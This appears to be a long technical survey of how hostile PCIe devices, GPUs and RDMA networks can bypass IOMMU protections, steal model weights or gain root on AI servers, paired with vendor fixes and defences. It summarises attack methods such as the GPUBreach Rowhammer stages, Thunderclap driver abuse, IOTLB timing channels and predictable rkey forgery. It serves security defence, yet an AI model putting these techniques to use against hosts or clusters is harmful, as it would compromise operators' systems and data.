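In *PCI*, Williams (2026), by then at NVIDIA, suggested a narrower rule in April. The patches enabled ATS for any device capable of CXL.cache, and Williams asked why the kernel did not check that the protocol was active on the link. Gunthorpe answered that CXL.cache might start after the IOMMU driver had made its choice. Enabling ATS unnecessarily would reduce performance only slightly, while leaving it off could stop the device from working. That reasoning concerns reliability. For security, enabling ATS unnecessarily is the worse mistake, because it lets a hostile device skip the page check.

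The patches kept the broader rule. Rödel (2026), the maintainer of Linux's IOMMU code, accepted the sixth version of *Allow ATS to be always on for certain ATS-capable devices* on 28 May 2026. It excludes untrusted devices, and the Arm driver does not keep ATS on for a device that the kernel is blocking.

The accepted patches do not include the setting Williams wanted. An administrator can still use `pci=noats`, but it turns off ATS for every device in the machine, so any CXL.cache device would lose access to host memory over that protocol. In *vfio/pci*, Nathan Chen (2026) proposed a more selective QEMU setting in June, which would control ATS on devices that the host passes to a virtual machine.

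### Hardware that also checks translated requests

An IOMMU could check translated requests against a table of device permissions arranged by physical address. Arm's SMMU specification includes such a table as an optional feature. The SMMU can look up the physical page in a translated request and reject the request if the device has no permission to use that page. In the earlier example, it could accept the card's read of e670000 and reject its read of e671000. AMD's secure ATS has the same purpose.

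The RISC-V IOMMU specification offers another approach for devices in virtual machines, where translation has two stages. The first stage converts the device's IOVA to a guest address, which the virtual machine treats as physical, and the second converts the guest address to a real physical address. Ordinary ATS gives the device the real address, but the RISC-V option returns the guest address, and the IOMMU performs the second conversion whenever the device uses it. A hostile device can still invent guest addresses, but the second stage maps them only to memory belonging to its own virtual machine.

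This protection could remove much of the speed that ATS provides. A request to a GPU has to take the same slow detour through the root complex whether it carries a guest address or an IOVA. A permission table avoids this slowdown because the device keeps the real address, but the IOMMU can check the table only for requests that reach it. If the direct translated control is on, a request to a GPU below the same switch still bypasses the check.

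CXL.cache requests are another gap. Lucero pointed out that they take a different route from PCIe requests, and knew of no current hardware that checked them in this way. Lucero thought designers could add such a check without losing the benefits of CXL.cache.

Operators cannot yet count on these features. In the January 2026 discussion, Lucero described checks on translated PCIe requests as something an administrator could configure, but Gunthorpe talked about enabling them in Linux "someday", and Williams referred to secure ATS "if that arrives". A server needs both a chip that includes the feature and a kernel that uses it. Without both, an operator who enables ATS for a network card must rely on the card to send only addresses that the IOMMU gave it.

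## Can a hostile device take over a host whose IOMMU is on?

A hostile device can take over some hosts through memory that the IOMMU allows it to use. Researchers demonstrated this with a fake network card in an attack published in 2019, and with an unmodified GPU running an ordinary user's program in one published in 2026. The IOMMU applied its tables correctly in both attacks. It limits which pages a device can reach, but it does not check what the device writes there, and the kernel may use those values without checking them.

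### The memory a driver shares with its device

A network driver and its card communicate through a ring buffer, a circular list in host memory. Each entry holds the address and length of a packet buffer. To send a packet, the driver adds an entry. The card reads the entry, fetches the packet and marks the entry as finished. The driver then unmaps the buffer. Storage drives and USB controllers use similar lists. The kernel has to map this memory for the device, so the device can access it while working, even in strict mode.

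The driver reads lengths, list positions and status flags from this memory and uses them. Suppose a device writes a length of 5,000 bytes for a message that the driver copies into a 4,000-byte buffer. If the driver does not check the length, the processor overwrites the 1,000 bytes after the buffer. The IOMMU cannot prevent this because the processor does the overwriting. The MMU normally doesn't prevent it either, because the kernel has permission to write to its own data.

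Markettos and colleagues compare this interface to system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. Kernel developers have spent decades hardening system calls against hostile programs, but they wrote most drivers on the assumption that the device could be trusted. A hostile device can also determine which driver the kernel uses, because the kernel picks the driver from an ID that the device reports.

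### A fake network card

The board that Markettos and colleagues used to test ATS could do a lot of damage without using ATS. It ran a complete software model of an Intel network card, taken from QEMU, so the host's normal driver exchanged real packets with it. A simpler device would have failed on some systems. FreeBSD, for example, exposed no memory to a board that only sent PCIe requests, or to one that reported a network card's ID but did not behave like a network card. Once the board emulated the card fully, the driver mapped packet buffers for it.

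Linux and FreeBSD left the IOMMU off by default, so the researchers turned it on before testing them.

| System | Use of the IOMMU | What the card could read | What the card could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 7, 8.1, and 10 Home and Pro | None | All memory | All memory |
| Windows 10 Enterprise | Protected only a small security kernel | Almost all other memory | Almost all other memory |
| macOS | On, with the same mappings for every device | Other devices' buffers, including decrypted VPN traffic | A function address in the kernel, which led to root access |
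| FreeBSD | On, with separate mappings for each device | Packet buffers and the control data beside them | A function address, which let the card choose what kernel code ran |
| Linux | On, with separate mappings for each device | Kernel data on shared pages, decrypted VPN traffic and messages between programs | Kernel data on some shared pages, including a table of functions |

The macOS attack relied on the IOMMU granting access to whole pages of memory. macOS keeps network packets in 256-byte blocks, which can hold control data next to the packet. One control field can contain the address of a function that the kernel calls when it frees the block. The card needed only the packet, but it could also write to the control data on the same page. The researchers had the card replace the function address and then report that it had sent the packet. The kernel freed the block and called the function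 they had chosen.

macOS loads its kernel at a random location, which should make a useful address hard to find. But Apple's storage and USB drivers had left a kernel address in memory that every device could read, and the researchers used it to work out the location. They then opened a terminal with root access. Because all devices shared the same mappings, even a board that did not imitate a network card could carry out the attack, though less precisely.

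Linux resisted this attack because it keeps such function addresses on different pages from the packet data. But the Linux driver took its 2-kilobyte packet buffers from a general pool of kernel memory, so unrelated kernel data could occupy the other half of a page. On a Fedora machine with a genuine Intel card, the researchers found a table of functions for rewriting network addresses on a page that the card could write to. A hostile card could have changed this table to send traffic to an outside server. The researchers describe this as possible but do not report doing it.

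A test board kept a page of Linux memory open by never reporting that it had finished with a buffer. The driver leaves a buffer mapped until the device reports that it has finished. Meanwhile, the kernel went on using the rest of the page, and the board read new data as it appeared. The data included messages between programs and addresses that revealed the kernel's memory layout. Strict invalidation does not stop this attack, because invalidation begins only when the driver unmaps the buffer.

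### The vendors' fixes

In macOS 10.12.4, Apple made the kernel scramble the function addresses with a secret value and moved the flags the attack had altered into memory that devices cannot reach. A device could still crash the kernel. Markettos and colleagues preferred Linux's approach of keeping function addresses on separate pages, but thought Apple had found that change too disruptive.

Microsoft introduced Kernel DMA Protection with Windows 10 version 1803. It uses the IOMMU to confine Thunderbolt devices, but only on computers that shipped with that version or whose makers supplied new firmware. The feature alone would not have stopped an attack like the one on macOS. The researchers had also found a function address in Windows network buffers, and confirmed with a debugger that changing it redirected kernel execution. Microsoft acknowledged that data on shared pages remained a concern.

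Linux's security team accepted that these attacks were within its threat model but said they were hard to solve for every environment Linux runs in. Intel's developers added the Thunderbolt port protections described earlier. The FreeBSD Project said malicious devices were outside the threat model for its security response.

Kernel developers could take device buffers from a separate memory pool with little overhead, which would keep kernel tables off those pages. Giving every buffer its own pages would protect more, but it would use more memory, put more pressure on the IOTLB and require changes to many drivers. Strict invalidation can also reduce throughput. Markettos and colleagues cite a loss of up to 80 per cent under heavy load, well above the 30 per cent that Rajapaksha and colleagues measured.

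### From a CUDA program to the GPU's page tables

Thunderclap required a purpose-built device, but *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gained root access to the host starting from an ordinary CUDA program on an unmodified GPU.

A GPU has its own memory management unit and keeps its page tables in GPU memory. Each process has separate tables, as on a CPU, and only NVIDIA's driver is supposed to change them. Each entry records whether its page is in GPU memory or host memory.

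The attack changes an entry using Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips. These chips store each bit as a small electric charge in cells arranged in rows. Activating one row many times rapidly can drain charge from the rows beside it and flip some of their bits. A program can therefore alter data it has no permission to write. In 2025 some of the same researchers had used Rowhammer on a GPU to make AI models less accurate, but had not gained control of the GPU's memory.

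GPUBreach gains that control in four stages:

1. The program searches GPU memory for bits that flip easily.
2. It gets the driver to place some of the program's own page tables over one of these weak spots.
3. It hammers the neighbouring rows until a flipped bit makes one of its entries point to a different page that it owns.
4. It gets the driver to put another page table in that page. The program can now edit this table with ordinary writes, and so map any page of GPU memory.

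The driver normally keeps page tables away from user data. But when the first 2-megabyte region of tables fills up, the driver takes the next region from the same pool as user data. The program detects this by timing its own memory accesses, because when GPU memory is almost full, a new region of tables pushes other data out to host memory and causes a noticeable delay.

Lin and colleagues searched six banks of memory on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud providers also rent out. They found 34 bits that flipped, nine of them in positions the attack could use. The search took about three and a half hours per bank. After that, gaining control of GPU memory took 17 seconds on average. The third stage succeeded in 44 per cent of 50 attempts, so the program usually had to repeat it.

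### Weights in another process

With this access, the program could read the memory of any other process on the same GPU. Lin and colleagues copied the weights of a running language model, about 16 gigabytes, in roughly a minute and a half. At that rate, copying the card's full 48 gigabytes would take about four and a half minutes.

They then tried to identify the model. They calculated simple statistics for each layer, such as the average weight and the share of zeros, and compared them with those of four known model families. Each copied model scored at least 0.97 out of 1 against its own family, even after fine-tuning, while the closest wrong match scored 0.94. They left recovering a working model from the copied weights to future work. If the architecture is known, this is probably easier than getting the weights.

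A long-running model is an easy target because its weights stay in place. The attack also recovered 44 encryption keys in 1,000 attempts, though each key stayed in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds.

The program could change other processes' memory too. The researchers altered one instruction in NVIDIA's mathematics library, which cut the accuracy of five image-recognition models from 57–80 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. A check of the weights would have missed this, because only the code had changed.

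### From the GPU to the host's kernel

The program could also edit a page-table entry to point to host memory. If the IOMMU were off or in pass-through mode, an attacker could then read weights in host memory without exploiting another flaw.

Lin and colleagues tested the harder case, in which the IOMMU restricted the GPU to memory that NVIDIA's driver had shared with it. This memory includes a queue for messages from the GPU's management processor and a buffer in which the GPU's memory management unit records page faults. Normally only these privileged parts of the GPU write there, but the CUDA program could too once it controlled the page tables. The IOMMU could not distinguish the program's writes from legitimate ones because both came from the same device and went to permitted pages.

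The researchers inspected the driver's code and found dozens of places where it used values from this memory without checking them. The code had some checks for the page-fault buffer, but only in debugging builds, not in the driver NVIDIA releases.

The researchers exploited the driver's failure to check a length. Each message includes the number of queue slots it occupies, and the driver copied that many slots into a fixed-size buffer. A false number made the copy run past the end of the buffer and overwrite control data that the driver used later. By choosing what the driver copied there, the researchers could change four bytes at any kernel address. They used this to give their own process root's identity.

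The attacker also has to know where the kernel is in memory. Lin and colleagues assumed that the attacker could learn this through other published techniques. The attack damaged the message queue, so the GPU needed a reset, but the host kept running and the attacker kept root access.

### Which GPUs are at risk

The researchers demonstrated the complete attack, from real bit flips to root access, on one RTX A6000 after turning off error correction (ECC). ECC stores extra bits that let the memory detect and repair small errors.

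| GPU or setting | Control of GPU memory through real bit flips | Takeover of the host |
|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 with ECC off | Demonstrated | Demonstrated |
| Laptop RTX 3080 and L4 server GPU | No bit flips observed | Demonstrated with simulated bit flips |
| GPUs with ECC on | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPUs divided by hardware partitioning (MIG) | Not tested | Not tested |
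| GPUs in confidential computing mode | Not tested | Not tested |

According to Lin and colleagues, nobody had demonstrated Rowhammer on the HBM in server GPUs. This gap matters most for large AI clusters, because they use GPUs with HBM, such as the H100. However, NVIDIA suggests in a security notice that Rowhammer may affect several generations of its GPUs, including Hopper, the H100's generation.

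The attack on the host depends on the driver rather than the type of GPU memory, and it worked on driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05. An attacker who gained control of an H100 by means other than bit flips, perhaps through its firmware, might be able to use the same driver flaws, so for a cluster those flaws are a bigger concern than the bit flips.

The attack also needs unified virtual memory, a feature that moves data between host and GPU memory automatically. All NVIDIA GPUs since the Pascal generation support it, but some virtual machine configurations turn it off.

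Lin and colleagues reported the attack to NVIDIA in November 2025 and later to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. NVIDIA replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice.

### Defences against GPUBreach

An operator's simplest defence is to turn on ECC. On GPUs like the A6000, it takes up 6.25 per cent of the memory and can slow the GPU by up to 10 per cent. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that left it off by default. ECC makes the attack harder but may not stop it, because typical ECC detects up to two wrong bits in a group, and attacks on processor memory have got past it by flipping three or more.

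NVIDIA could also change the driver to always keep page tables away from user data, so that a program could no longer hammer its own rows to change a neighbouring table. Another option is to restrict small memory pages. With the smallest pages, a program needs only about 1 gigabyte of data to fill a region of page tables, but with 2-megabyte pages it would need 256 gigabytes, more than these GPUs hold. However, this restriction could make data transfers between the host and the GPU up to 256 times slower in some cases. A more thorough hardware change would attach a cryptographic code to each page-table entry so that the GPU could detect tampering.

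The driver could protect the host by copying everything it receives from the GPU into private memory and checking it before use. This would block the route to root access even if an attacker controlled the GPU, but it would not protect weights in GPU memory, which the attacker can read before attacking the host. A shared GPU therefore also needs protection for its page tables.

### Values that change after a check

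A driver can check a value and still use a bad one, because the device may be able to change shared memory after the check. Suppose the driver reads a length of 3,000 bytes from shared memory and confirms that the message fits in a 4,000-byte buffer, then reads the length again when it starts copying. If the device has changed the length to 5,000 between the two reads, the copy runs past the end of the buffer.

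Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. In 2025, Johannesmeyer, Isemann and colleagues searched for such flaws with DMARacer, a system for detecting races between drivers and devices. Lin and colleagues report that DMARacer found races in driver code, including flaws of this kind that a malicious device could exploit. To take over a machine, an attacker would still have to win the race and then exploit the bad value.

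The usual remedy is to read the value once into private memory, check that copy and use only the copy from then on. Bounce buffers keep unrelated data off a shared page, but the driver still has to check that the contents are safe to use.

Markettos and colleagues estimated that millions of lines of driver code are exposed to devices, and doubted that even careful review would make it safe. An AI server uses only a few kinds of device, so its operator could start by reviewing the GPU, network and storage drivers and removing the rest. Removing drivers would also leave fewer weak ones for a hostile card to exploit.

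### Bit flips in host memory

A PCIe device can also use Rowhammer on the host's own memory. The IOMMU checks the address of each request but does not stop a device from reading a permitted page over and over. If the page lies next to a weak row, these reads may flip bits in memory that the device has no permission to access.

Dumitru and colleagues tested this on three desktop computers. On two older machines with DDR3 memory, they flipped bits with commercially available boards that each sent a request about every 117 nanoseconds. One board was in an internal slot and the other was connected through Thunderbolt.

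DDR4 memory was harder to attack. Its chips detect rows that a program or device accesses unusually often, and refresh the rows beside them. To overwhelm this protection on the test machine, an attacker had to hammer at least eight rows. The processor's memory controller also hindered the attack by grouping requests for the same row, so it activated the row fewer times.

The researchers reprogrammed the board to send requests as often as every 17 nanoseconds, but speed alone was not enough to flip bits. They then measured how the controller reordered requests and found that it chose from a window of about 21. They sent requests in timed bursts to keep the controller from grouping them. Over a direct PCIe connection, the best timings reproduced nearly all the bit flips they had already found with software on the host. Over Thunderbolt, they reproduced about 80 per cent.

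They also reproduced about 80 per cent with the IOMMU on, but they had installed their own kernel driver on the host, which placed the board's buffers in rows they knew to be next to weak ones. A hostile device would normally have to accept whatever buffers its driver gave it. The IOMMU therefore does not block the physical effect, but whether a device could find and exploit a weak row without such help remains untested by this experiment.

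Dumitru and colleagues did not use the bit flips to read secrets or take over a machine, and they tested only desktop-class Intel processors. Server processors can answer a device's reads from their cache, so repeated reads may never reach the memory chips. The researchers thought an attacker might get around this but did not try it.

An earlier attack, Throwhammer, caused bit flips through RDMA network cards, which is some reason for concern about AI clusters. The attack targeted a particular data-storage program, and Dumitru and colleagues say it can bypass the IOMMU's isolation.

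ECC would reduce the risk in host memory too, and operators can test their memory modules and replace weak ones. Refreshing memory twice as often also helps, but it uses more power and slows the machine. Dumitru and colleagues suggest that PCIe switches or the root complex could limit how many requests a device sends each second. Under such a limit, a device could still transfer data at full speed by sending fewer, larger requests.

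### Clues from the shared translation cache

Devices that share an IOTLB cannot use each other's translations, but each device can affect which translations stay in the cache. An attacker who controls one device can use this to learn when another is active.

The attacker fills part of the cache with translations for its own device and waits. If another device needs that part of the cache, its translation pushes out one of the attacker's. The attacker then repeats its requests and times them. A slow request means the IOMMU had to look up the address again, so the other device was probably active.

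Tiemann, Eisenbarth and Weissman (2023) tried this in *IOTLB-SC* with a programmable card that shared an IOMMU with an NVIDIA T4 GPU. A missing translation added about 325 to 425 nanoseconds to a request. The card could detect when a database running on the GPU processed a query. The traces looked much the same whether a query returned no rows or 409,600, but they were longer for larger results. In this test the card learned that a query had run and roughly how long it took, but none of the data.

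Attackers can learn more when the timing of a device's activity is revealing. In *DEVIOUS*, Kim, Park and colleagues used an NVIDIA A100 assigned to one virtual machine to monitor a network card assigned to another. Each keystroke in a remote login session sends a packet, and each packet made the card use the same part of the IOTLB. The GPU detected the packets to within about 0.8 milliseconds on average. People typically pause about 240 milliseconds between keystrokes, so this was accurate enough to record someone's typing rhythm, which can help an attacker guess what they typed.

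An attacker can also do this from another machine. Kim and colleagues used RDMA to make a server's network card send DMA requests and timed the replies, but network delays hid the small difference between a hit and a miss. They increased the difference by repeating their requests in the original order. After another device pushed out one translation, each of the attacker's requests pushed out the translation needed by the next, so eight requests missed instead of one. The average difference rose from 1,145 processor cycles to 6,323.

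From a single trace, this method could show with 89 per cent accuracy whether another user had requested a particular item from a database. It could also identify which of 100 websites someone had opened on the server, because the browser used the GPU to draw each page. Accuracy was 99 per cent with 100 websites and 87 per cent with 300. In these controlled tests, the person visited only websites on the list, and activity from other devices would make the attack less accurate.

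None of these attacks read the contents of memory, so they could not copy a model's weights directly. Two cooperating programs could use the cache to pass data secretly between virtual machines. Kim and colleagues reached about 40.6 kilobits a second this way. At that speed, sending 16 gigabytes of weights would take about 36 days, and the sender would need to have access to them already. The channel would be far more practical for sending a password or an encryption key.

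Chip makers could divide the cache so that different tenants' devices don't compete for the same entries, but each device would then have less space and might run more slowly. Kim and colleagues also built a detector that uses the processor's counters to look for unusual IOTLB activity and adds less than 5 per cent to running time. On servers with several IOMMUs, an operator can avoid the problem by connecting different tenants' devices to different IOMMUs.

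## Who on an RDMA network can read a machine's registered memory?

RDMA lets other machines read a server's memory by design, so an attacker on the network may not need a hostile device or a driver flaw. The server's network card accepts or rejects requests by comparing numbers in each packet with its own tables. The most important is the rkey, a 32-bit number that a remote machine must send to access a block of memory. Researchers who tested commercial cards in 2021 and 2022 could predict many of these numbers, and ordinary RDMA traffic carries them unencrypted.

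### Protection domains, regions and rkeys

A program must register memory with the network card before other machines can access that memory. The program first creates a protection domain, which links a set of connections to the memory they may use. It then registers a memory region in that domain and sets access flags that determine whether remote machines may read or write the region. The program gets back a local key for its own requests and a remote key (rkey) to send to other machines.

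Each end of a connection is a queue pair, which has a 24-bit number and belongs to one protection domain. *Noisy Neighbor* (2025), a paper on RDMA attacks in container clouds, distinguishes two-sided from one-sided transfers. In a two-sided transfer, the receiving program has to prepare a buffer for the message. In a one-sided transfer, the remote machine must supply a memory address and an rkey, and the server's network card reads or writes at that address without involving the server's program.

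An rkey does not specify which machine may use it. *SRDMA* (Taranov, 2021) notes that any endpoint with the rkey can access the memory. A program can restrict access further by creating a memory window, which covers part of a region and has its own rkey. One type of window accepts requests from only one queue pair.

### One remote read, check by check

Suppose a new server needs to copy weights from a running one. The two have a connection, and the running server has sent the rkey and address of a buffer. The new server's read request contains the running server's queue pair number, a packet sequence number, the rkey, the address and a length. The running server's card then makes a series of checks, which Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022), in *NeVerMore*, and Xing, Hsu and colleagues, in *Bedrock*, describe:

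1. The card verifies the packet's checksums and looks for a connection that matches both the queue pair number and the sender's network address.
2. It compares the sequence number with the one it expects next.
3. It checks that the rkey belongs to a region in that queue pair's protection domain.
4. It checks that the region allows remote reads and that the requested range lies inside it.
5. It reads the data by DMA, from host memory or through the GPU's BAR, and sends it back.

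The IOMMU can see only step 5, which looks like any other permitted read by the card.

The card drops any request that fails a check. It does not notify the server's program of dropped requests or successful reads, so the program's logs will not show who copied the buffer.

None of these checks involves a password or a signature. The checksum detects accidental damage, but anyone can calculate a valid one. NVIDIA writes that the rkey check prevents unauthorised reads and writes "even in the face of an active attack". That is a fair claim if the attacker has to guess at random among 4.3 billion keys, but not if they can work out or observe the right one.

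### Keys that an attacker can predict

Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues (2021), in *ReDMArk*, showed that attackers often can work it out. Taranov and Rothenberger list ten vulnerabilities and six attacks from the study. Xing and colleagues summarise how cards from Broadcom and Mellanox, now part of NVIDIA, chose the numbers an attacker needs:

| Number | Length | Why an attacker can find it |
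|---|---|---|
| Queue pair number | 24 bits | The card adds one for each new queue pair |
| rkey | 32 bits | Broadcom cards add 256 each time; other weaknesses include fixed starting values and one generator for all protection domains |
| Memory address | 64 bits | The usual randomisation of addresses does not cover memory exposed by RDMA |
| Packet sequence number | 24 bits | Many programs start from a fixed value, and an attacker can try every value in 10 seconds on Mellanox cards or 23 on Broadcom cards |

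If a server with a Broadcom card registers 1,000 regions in a row, a client that knows one rkey can calculate the other 999 rkeys by repeatedly adding or subtracting 256.

The easiest way to steal weights with a predicted key is to be a legitimate client of the same server. The client opens its own connection, then presents the rkey of a region meant for another client. If the server put both clients' queue pairs in one protection domain, the card accepts the request and sends the data to the attacker. The attacker doesn't need root access. Rothenberger and colleagues found that many open-source RDMA systems used a single protection domain for everything. Xing and colleagues examined 13 public systems and found that none used memory windows.

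An attacker who isn't a client can forge packets that appear to belong to someone else's connection. In ReDMArk, this required root on the attacking machine. Forged writes are dangerous because they change the server's memory at once. Forged reads are less useful because the server's network card sends the data to the real client, so the attacker would also have to intercept the reply.

### Forged packets without root

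NeVerMore showed that an attacker who shares a network card with the victim does not need root. The attack exploited two gaps in the design. Cards let a program create a queue pair aimed at any remote queue pair, even one that another local program is already using. RDMA packets also omit the sender's queue pair number. An ordinary user can therefore create a near-copy of another user's connection, and the remote card cannot distinguish the two connections' packets. This worked even against connections that the kernel had created.

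Taranov and colleagues examined 31 cards of five models, from the Mellanox ConnectX-3, ConnectX-5 and ConnectX-6 Dx lines and two Broadcom lines. After each restart, every card numbered its queue pairs in sequence from a low starting value. On a 25-gigabit ConnectX-6 Dx, the team's tool tried all 16.8 million sequence numbers in 1.6 seconds.

The copied connections never received acknowledgements from the remote card, so each one stalled after 128 packets and the tool had to keep opening or resetting connections. Replies to forged reads would presumably have gone to the victim too.

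The team used the method against NVMe over Fabrics, a protocol that gives servers access to flash drives in other machines. Without administrator rights, they overwrote blocks on a remote drive. In another test, they wrote false data into the buffer of a client reading from the drive. An attacker could use either attack to tamper with a model as a server saves or loads it, but the team didn't copy data out in either test.

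The team also compared two storage programs. SPDK, a toolkit that runs outside the kernel, registered memory at a predictable address once and kept using the same key. The Linux kernel's program registered each buffer for a single request and then invalidated the key, which made it mostly resistant to forged writes into memory. GPU software that keeps buffers registered to save time is closer to SPDK in this respect.

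How much this matters depends on who shares a network card. Taranov and colleagues assumed that users were not separated by each having a virtual version of the card. Their attack fits a research cluster where several people log in to the same machine. A cloud customer who rents whole servers doesn't share a card with other customers, but the customer's own users and programs may still share one.

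The cards in both studies are also older than the ConnectX-7 and ConnectX-8 in recent GPU servers, so the results do not show how the newer cards generate their numbers. But the packet format still has no field for the sender's queue pair number. *JANUS* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still treats predictable keys and hijacked connections as threats to RDMA clouds.

### Newer work and a software flaw

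*Noisy Neighbor* and *MTRDMA* (2026) both deal with attackers who slow down other tenants by exhausting a shared card's resources. *MTRDMA* limits how many queue pairs and memory regions each tenant can create, but not who can read those regions. Its limits cut a victim's slowdown from 94.5 per cent to 0.08 per cent.

Ordinary network filters identify traffic by its addresses, ports and protocol, so they can't distinguish an RDMA read from an RDMA write on the same route. RDMA data packets also bypass the kernel, so filters in the operating system can't inspect them. In JANUS, Chen and colleagues control access with a filter on NVIDIA's BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors. The filter inspects every packet and can, for instance, allow a client to read from a server but not write to it. In their tests, it kept up with a 200-gigabit network, with latency below 5 microseconds.

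A filter of this kind would probably miss bugs in the server's own software. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-64269* describes one in `rtrs-srv`, a Linux kernel module that serves data over RDMA. A remote client could specify a length larger than the intended buffer and receive the host memory beyond it. The client probably did not need to guess an rkey, because the server's software initiated the transfer itself.

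Timing can also show a client which data someone has used recently in memory the client is not allowed to read. The attack in *Pythia*, by Tsai, Payer and Zhang, works because a network card keeps some of its address data in a small internal memory and takes longer to fetch the rest from the host. Like the IOTLB attacks, it can reveal recent use of the data but not its contents.

### Partitions on InfiniBand

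On InfiniBand, an operator can also use partitions to limit which machines can send each other packets. Every data packet carries a 16-bit partition key, in which 15 bits identify the partition and the top bit gives the type of membership. Full members can communicate with every member of the partition, but limited members can communicate only with full ones. According to Oracle's *Implementing InfiniBand Partitioning across OVM RAC Clusters*, a port can belong to at most 128 partitions.

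Every device belongs to a default partition, which the subnet manager, the network's central controller, uses to communicate with it. If the devices are full members of this partition, any two of them can exchange packets over it, so the other partitions provide little isolation.

Oracle rents out InfiniBand clusters on which customers have root access to whole servers. Oracle says it gives each customer's cluster its own partition. Customers' servers also belong to the default partition, but only as limited members, so through it they can reach the subnet manager but not each other. The network card's firmware and the adjacent switch both check the partition key. If an attacker controls the server, the switch's check is more dependable, although Oracle also sets the cards to accept only signed firmware.

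The subnet manager identifies the members of a partition by GUID, a 64-bit hardware identifier. NVIDIA says hardware maintains GUIDs, which helps restrict spoofing, but Oracle's engineers found that a user with root access could change them. If an attacker copied another customer's GUID, the subnet manager might detect the duplicate and disconnect both customers' cards.

Oracle now records every GUID in the factory and gives the subnet manager a map of the whole network. If a GUID appears at the wrong port, the manager disables only that port.

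On its Ethernet clusters, Oracle makes a server authenticate through the 802.1X standard before it can use the RDMA network. The switch then restricts the server's port to the right cluster. On either type of network, these controls keep other customers' packets out, but two programs inside the same partition still depend on the network card to protect their memory from each other.

### If the subnet manager or a switch is compromised

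The subnet manager sends its commands over the same InfiniBand network that carries users' data, so a customer with root might try to send such commands too. The main defence is a 64-bit management key (M_Key). Once the subnet manager has set a device's M_Key, the device ignores commands to change its settings unless they include the key.

NVIDIA's network management software, UFM, can give each port its own M_Key, but an administrator has to turn this on. The software calculates each key from the port's GUID and one master key. GUIDs are not secret, so anyone who obtains the master key could probably calculate every port's key. Oracle gives every device its own key and replaces the keys daily. It also locks customers' cards so that they can't send subnet management commands.

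Setting all this up by hand can take days. NVIDIA now offers ready-made security profiles that configure partitions, management keys and GUID checks together.

An attacker who took over the subnet manager could add a machine to any partition, because the cards and switches follow the tables that the manager gives them. To read memory, that machine would still need a valid rkey and a connection that the target server accepts, or it would have to forge packets as in ReDMArk.

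A compromised switch can copy any unencrypted weights that pass through it. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025), a design for a programmable RDMA card, notes that RoCE has no direct support for encryption and exposes both headers and contents. Native InfiniBand does not encrypt data by default either. The switch can also read the rkeys, addresses and sequence numbers in the headers, so the attacker does not have to guess them. The switch could then use them to send its own read requests for other parts of a registered region and capture the replies.

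Neither kind of attacker gains access to memory that the server has not registered, unless there is another flaw.

### Encrypting RDMA traffic

Programs cannot easily add encryption themselves. TLS, which protects web traffic, normally runs on the processor as it sends and receives data, but a one-sided read does not involve the processor of the machine being read. A program could encrypt the data before registering it, but a GPU needs plaintext weights to run a model. Practical schemes therefore encrypt packets on the network card.

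IPsec is a standard for encrypting internet traffic, and the ConnectX-6 Dx network card can apply it to RoCE. It hides the rkeys from switches and blocks forged packets from other machines. But it uses one set of rules for all traffic between two network addresses, so everyone who shares a card also shares its protection, which is why NeVerMore's forged packets got through. IPsec doesn't work on native InfiniBand.

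**PSP** is Google's protocol for encryption on the network card, with separate keys for each connection. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) says many RDMA cards have this kind of hardware encryption, which uses no processor time. It also says a lack of encryption has largely confined RDMA to traffic within a cluster.

sRDMA, a research design published by Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues in 2020, protects each queue pair separately and also works on InfiniBand. A network card at full speed can use up all 16.8 million sequence numbers in about 80 milliseconds, after which an attacker could resend an old packet whose number had become valid again. sRDMA prevents this by keeping a 64-bit count at both ends. It also adds cryptographic checks on which part of a region a client may use, so a guessed rkey is no longer enough to gain access.

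**Ultra Ethernet**, a newer standard for AI and supercomputing networks, has an optional security layer that encrypts and authenticates packets within a group of machines called a secure domain. This protects the group from outsiders and the switches. Members still rely on the memory checks at each network card for protection from one another.

| Remedy | Hides data from switches | Separates programs on one card | Stops a client that guesses an rkey | Main cost |
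|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPsec | Yes | No | No | 32 extra bytes per packet, and cards that support it |
| PSP | Yes | Yes, if each connection has its own key | No | Cards that support it, and software to manage keys |
| sRDMA | Yes | Yes | Yes, with its extended memory checks | 16 extra bytes per packet, and a change to the RDMA protocol |
| Ultra Ethernet security | Yes | Depends on how the operator sets up the domains | No | New network cards and key management |
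| JANUS filter | No | Yes, if the rules distinguish their connections | Only if a rule blocks the request | A programmable card in every server |

The extra bytes enlarge a packet with 4,096 bytes of data by only 0.8 per cent with IPsec and 0.4 per cent with sRDMA. Memory on the card may be a tighter limit, because the card has to store keys and counters for every connection. By Taranov's figures, 10,000 connections need about 320 kilobytes with IPsec and 100 kilobytes with sRDMA if it derives its keys from one key for the protection domain.

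IPsec or PSP is the more realistic choice today for an operator worried about switches, since sRDMA exists only as a prototype. Encryption does little to stop a legitimate client from misusing its access, because the card decrypts the client's request and accepts it if the rkey is right.

### A GPU buffer open for remote reading

Suppose a server holds 40 gigabytes of weights in one GPU and registers them as a single region that allows remote reads. A new server connects, receives the rkey and copies the weights. A monitoring service also has a connection to the first server, in the same protection domain, but never receives the rkey. The network uses no encryption.

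| Who | Can they read the weights? |
|---|---|
| The new server | Yes, as often as it likes while the key is valid |
| The monitoring service | Yes, if it obtains or predicts the rkey and address |
| A client in another protection domain on the server | No, because the card rejects the rkey |
| A machine in the same partition without a connection | Not normally, because replies to forged requests go to the real client |
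| A customer in another partition | No, unless the customer gets into this partition |
| A switch between the two servers | Yes, by copying the data in transit or using the rkey from a packet |

The rkey does not expire on its own. It normally works until the program cancels the registration or exits, or until NVIDIA's driver withdraws the GPU memory. A registration cache may keep the region open long after the new server has finished. Closing the new server's connection stops only that connection, so the monitoring service could go on reading. Removing the new server from the partition leaves the key valid for everyone else.

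*An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) recommends rkeys that last only a short time and cover little memory. A time limit alone would have to be very short to prevent copying. At 400 gigabits a second, copying 40 gigabytes takes 0.8 seconds, so a key that lasts a minute allows 75 complete copies. A time limit would still help if the key leaked after it expired, for example through a log file.

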